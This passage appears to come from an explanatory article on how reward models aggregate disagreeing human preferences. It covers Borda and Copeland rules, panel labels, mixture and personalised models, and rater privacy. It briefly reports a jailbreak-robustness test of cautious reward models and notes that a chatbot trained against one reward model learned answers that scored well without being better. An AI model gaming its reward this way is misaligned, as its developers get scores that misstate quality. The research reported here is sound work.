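An analyst who knows the panel size can correct the distortion. For panels of three, the minority's share *p* and its share of the labels *q* satisfy *q* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so *p* is 30 percent when *q* = 0.216. A thousand labels are enough to estimate *p* to within about two percentage points. If the analyst wrongly assumed panels of five, the estimate would be 34 percent.

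This correction also assumes that the minority is equally large for every prompt. Suppose that no raters want a short answer for half of the prompts, but 60 percent do for the other half. The average is still 30 percent, but panels of three now choose the short answer 32.4 percent of the time, and the formula gives an estimate of 38 percent. To avoid this error, the analyst would need several panels' labels for the same prompt, or a good way of grouping similar prompts.

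An analyst cannot tell from the labels alone which raters prefer short answers. The analyst must also know who sat on each panel, and the panels must overlap. If raters are assigned to panels at random, a rater's preference shows up in the decisions of the panels they sat on.

| The rater prefers | Panels of three that choose the short answer | Panels of five that choose the short answer |
|---|---|---|
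| short answers | 51% | 35% |
| long answers | 9% | 8% |

Suppose each rater serves on ten panels of three, with new co-panelists each time, and the analyst concludes that a rater prefers short answers if at least three of the ten panels chose them. This conclusion would be right for about 95 percent of the raters who prefer short answers and about 95 percent of those who don't. The analyst still could not detect a lone dissenter in a small pool, as in the example of the five judges.

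### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

The usual loss function comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

where σ is the same sigmoid function as in DeepGroup. According to this model, all raters have the same underlying scores and disagree only by chance. If that is false, training still finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the actual ones, in a sense that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes precise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores put the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

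The proof is short. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*, and count a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win. Suppose there are *m* answers and raters compare every pair equally often. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to each score is zero, so for every answer *a*,

Σ_b [σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) − *p*(*a*, *b*)] = 0

Moving *p* to the other side and dividing by *m* gives

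(1/*m*) Σ_b *p*(*a*, *b*) = (1/*m*) Σ_b σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

The left side is the share of comparisons that *a* wins. Under Borda, each person gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it, so this share puts the answers in the same order as their Borda totals. The right side is the same increasing function of the score *r*(*a*) for every answer, so one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda total. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

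The result requires enough data to know the shares exactly, a model that can give each answer any score, and the existence of a best fit. There is no best fit if one answer wins every comparison, because raising its score always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for large scores, which keeps the scores finite and preserves their order.

If some answers appear more often than others, an answer's wins against each opponent are weighted by how often that opponent appears. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three answers. The first two answers appear equally often and the third is rare. Raising the third answer's share of the data from 2 to 4 percent changes which of the other two ranks highest, although nobody's preferences have changed.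 The paper also proves that *direct preference optimization*, a popular method that trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model, follows the Borda count in the same way.

Real reward models don't meet the condition that every answer can have any score, because one network scores all the answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. The Borda result is therefore a guide to what training aims for, but a particular model may depart from it.

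Majority labels lead to a different voting rule, the *Copeland rule*. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each label shows what most of the whole population prefers, training ranks answers by how many of these majority contests they win. Labels from small random panels produce a rule between the two. The table shows how often each answer wins against the other two, on average, in a large population where 60 percent rank *a* over *b* over *c* and 40 percent rank *b* over *c* over *a*. These are the same proportions as in the five-member group for which plurality and Borda disagreed.

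| Labels from | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| individuals | 60% | **70%** | 20% |
| panels of three | 65% | **68%** | 18% |
| panels of five | **68%** | 66% | 16% |
| the whole population | **100%** | 50% | 0% |

By the same proof, the answer with the highest percentage gets the highest score. Merely enlarging the panels from three to five members changes the best answer from *b* to *a*. An analyst who wants to infer the raters' preferences from a reward model therefore has to know how the developers made the labels.

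### What pooled comparisons cannot show

Suppose half of a population ranks answer *a* over *b* over *c* and the other half has the opposite ranking. In a second population, half rank *a* over *c* over *b* and the other half have the reverse ranking. In both populations, exactly half the people prefer any one answer to any other, so a developer can't tell the populations apart from pooled comparisons, however many there are. The difference matters if the developer is looking for a compromise, because *b* is everyone's second choice in the first population but the last choice of half the second.

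Two comparisons by the same rater solve the problem. Suppose each rater compares *a* with *b* and then *b* with *c*.

| One rater's two choices | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* | 50% | 0% |
| *b* over *a*, *c* over *b* | 50% | 0% |
| *a* over *b*, *c* over *b* | 0% | 50% |
| *b* over *a*, *b* over *c* | 0% | 50% |

With three answers, such linked choices can reveal how common each of the six rankings is. Anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* must have the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, and each of the other five rankings likewise produces a pair of choices that no other ranking does. The analyst needs to know that the same person made both choices, but not who that person was.

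With four answers, pairs of choices cannot determine the share of people who hold each ranking without further assumptions. There are 24 possible rankings, and therefore 23 independent shares, since the shares sum to one. Pairs of choices supply at most 21 independent figures, six from the individual comparisons and 15 from the ways to combine two of them.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, overcome this by assuming that each answer has a known list of features and that each person values an answer by a weighted sum of them. If the analyst can find pairs of answers that differ in any desired combination of features, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights in the population, while one identifies only the average weights. For example, if the population consists of two equally large camps with opposite weights, every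 comparison splits 50–50, whatever the camps disagree about. Ge and colleagues also prove that one question per person can be enough if it asks whether the person *strongly* prefers one answer.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a 50–50 split can come from two firm camps, from raters who all choose at random, or from raters who have no preference but must pick something. They propose asking some raters the same question twice to distinguish firm camps from random choices. Suppose 70 percent of choices favour the long answer, so that two different raters disagree 42 percent of the time. If a rater who answers twice also contradicts herself 42 percent of the time, everyone has the same weak leaning. If raters never contradict themselves, the population consists of two camps. The two answers must be independent, but a rater who remembers her first answer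 may repeat it to seem consistent. Developers can find out how many raters have no preference by letting them say so.

Comparisons also omit how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose including this information makes a response one point less useful to 80 percent of users and ten points more useful to the other 20 percent. Average usefulness then rises by 1.2 points. If the 20 percent gain only two points, the average falls by 0.4. In both cases, 80 percent of raters prefer the response without the information, so the reward model learns to score responses that include it lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average usefulness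 from comparisons alone.

This is consistent with the result of Ge and colleagues, who can find the answer with the highest average value from one comparison per person because they give everyone's list of weights the same overall length. That assumption limits how much more one person can care than another, and the comparisons alone cannot provide that limit.

### Estimating disagreement without identities

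Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, *distributional preference learning* estimates an average score μ and a standard deviation *s* for each answer, and predicts that raters prefer *a* to *b* with probability

Φ([μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)] / √(*s*(*a*)² + *s*(*b*)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, *categorical* version estimates how likely each of several fixed scores is. A large spread suggests that something the model can't see, such as who the rater was, affects the choices.

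One test of the method used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model's input did not include the standard used for each pair. In the version with averages and standard deviations, the answers themselves explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the two combined. This lower figure showed that the method had detected the two different standards in the combined data.

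The researchers then used the spread to make the reward model more cautious, judging each answer by the first percentile of its scores. They tested this on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
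| average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| average and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution roughly halved the standard model's rate of preferring harmful answers and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. This is good evidence that the estimated spread is useful, but weaker evidence that the spread measures how much people disagree, because the hidden difference in this experiment was between two sets of instructions.

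If all average scores are equal, the formula predicts 50 percent for every pair, whatever the spreads are, so the 50–50 results of the two populations do not reveal the spreads. The formula also assumes that the scores of the two answers are independent, but raters in the first population who love *a* always dislike *c*.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that, even when the averages differ, doubling every average and standard deviation leaves all predictions unchanged. They fix the scale with two *anchors*, thresholds that divide answers into bad, normal and good. If 84 percent of judgements put an answer above the lower threshold and half put it above the upper one, its average score lies at the upper threshold and its standard deviation equals the distance between the two thresholds.

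Adding the anchors raised the accuracy of a small model trained on the MultiPref dataset from 73.2 percent to between 78.4 and 82.1 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. However, the anchor labels in these experiments came from other AI models, so some of the gain may come from the extra judgements of quality, and the estimated spread may not match the spread of opinion among people.

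Fang and colleagues also compared two models trained on several raters' choices about the same pair of answers. One model learned from the share of raters who preferred each answer, and the other learned from majority labels.

| Training data | Test | Accuracy with vote shares | Accuracy with majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% |
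| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% |

Vote shares led to higher accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but the largest single advantage was for majority labels. Vote shares had a clearer advantage in the predicted probabilities. On PPE-P, the average squared error of these probabilities was 0.236 with vote shares and 0.295 with majority labels after training on MultiPref, and 0.267 and 0.285 respectively after training on HelpSteer3. The researchers also used the MultiPref reward models to train a chatbot. With the majority-label model, the chatbot soon produced answers that scored well without being better. This deterioration was slower with the vote-share model.

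Vote shares still do not show who disagreed, or whether the same people disagreed each time. Halpern and colleagues describe an approach that does not need this information. It trains a small collection of reward models so that the share of models preferring each answer matches the share of raters who do. A chatbot could then offer several answers, or vary its answers as opinion varies. But for the two 50–50 populations, a pair of models with the first population's rankings fits as well as a pair with the second's. The collection reproduces the amount of disagreement on each question, but it may not contain anyone's actual preferences.

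### Using several choices by the same person

A *mixture model* assumes that raters belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own preferences. A computer estimates which group each rater probably belongs to, uses these estimates to update the groups' preferences, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. Suppose one group chooses short answers 90 percent of the time, an equally large group does so 10 percent of the time, and each rater makes one choice. The total is 50–50, as it would be if everyone chose at random, so the choices provide no evidence that the groups exist. If each rater makes two choices, a rater's choices match 82 percent of the time with two groups but 50 percent with random choices. Once the analyst has identified the groups, a rater who chose the short answer twice is 81 times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second.

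Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of types in some models with structured preferences, and that asking raters to pick the best of three answers can also work. For example, best-of-three choices would distinguish the two 50–50 populations, because nobody in the first would pick *b* and nobody in the second would pick *c*.

With more choices per person, developers can train a *personalised reward model*. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method called LoRe, which learns a small number *K* of basic reward functions that all raters share. Each rater *n* has *K* weights, and the rater's own reward function is the weighted sum

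*R*ₙ = *w*ₙ₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ_K *v*_K

The basic functions might, for example, reflect brevity, warmth and caution. Adding a new person takes few comparisons because LoRe only has to estimate *K* weights for them. DeepGroup also represents each person by a list of numbers, but LoRe can fit its numbers to the person's own choices. A person's predicted rewards are more meaningful than their weights, since different basic functions with different weights can give exactly the same rewards. Developers can use the predicted rewards to rank the answers for each rater and then apply a voting rule they have chosen openly.

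Knowing about individuals also helps train a single chatbot for everyone. Shirali and colleagues recommend maximizing the average reward across types of user, and prove that anonymous comparisons cannot identify this average. They show how to correct direct preference optimization approximately if each choice comes with a second choice by the same user. An exact method exists if every type of user has judged every pair, but it can learn only from pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no exact method that trains the chatbot directly on comparisons can use the other pairs. To use those pairs, developers would first have to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computing power and storage.

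### Should developers recover individual preferences?

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) bases its case partly on the claim that a merged reward model cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. That is not always true, because enough pooled choices between the same two answers do distinguish 100 percent support from 50 percent. But a single majority label does not, and even pooled choices cannot show whether an even split comes from two opposing camps or from indifference.

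The better argument concerns minorities with strong preferences, such as the students who need a Pell Grant. Shirali and colleagues describe a case where one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium length. The medium summary has the lowest average value, but it beats each of the others in 50.3 percent of comparisons and so gets the highest score. This lead is tiny, but Halpern and colleagues note that training a chatbot hard to maximise its score can turn such a lead into a large change in behaviour. A personalised chatbot could give most users the length they want.

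Recovering preferences would also let outsiders audit how raters' preferences are merged. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) suggests using the principles of voting theory to check what a trained system does with people's preferences. An auditor must know something about who made which choices to find out whether the system's errors fall mainly on one group of raters, and a company that keeps only majority labels discards that information.

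Others think a collective verdict is the right target for some questions. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than what a particular user likes. For example, a user who prefers false medical advice should not get it. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised chatbots may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. They also describe the Borda winner as a compromise to which no group strongly objects, which is a more favourable picture than the one in the summary example. On this view, the medium summary is a reasonable choice if everyone has to read the same one.

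Much of this disagreement is about how to use the preferences, and developers can often settle it without knowing what any individual prefers. To choose a fair compromise, they need to know how preferences are distributed in the population, which they can estimate from linked comparisons. They need to know a particular person's preferences only if they intend to treat that person differently.

The distinction also matters for privacy. Raters may judge answers about religion, politics or health, and a long series of choices under one name amounts to a profile of the person. Merging the choices into majority labels gives limited protection if the panels' membership leaks, since ten panels of three can be enough to infer most raters' preferences correctly. A company that wants only the distribution of preferences could instead give each pair of choices a random code and never store a name. The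 differential privacy methods used for elections could further protect the published totals, but would make them somewhat less accurate.

Even a complete record of one person's choices may misrepresent what that person wants. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) considers someone who has to say whether a runaway trolley should spare 1,000 strangers or their own mother. This person may have two firm priorities that conflict, in which case a forced choice records a preference they do not have. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. People may also have priorities about a system's overall behaviour, such as not harming one group more often than another. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases cannot detect some of these priorities, however many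 comparisons the person answers.
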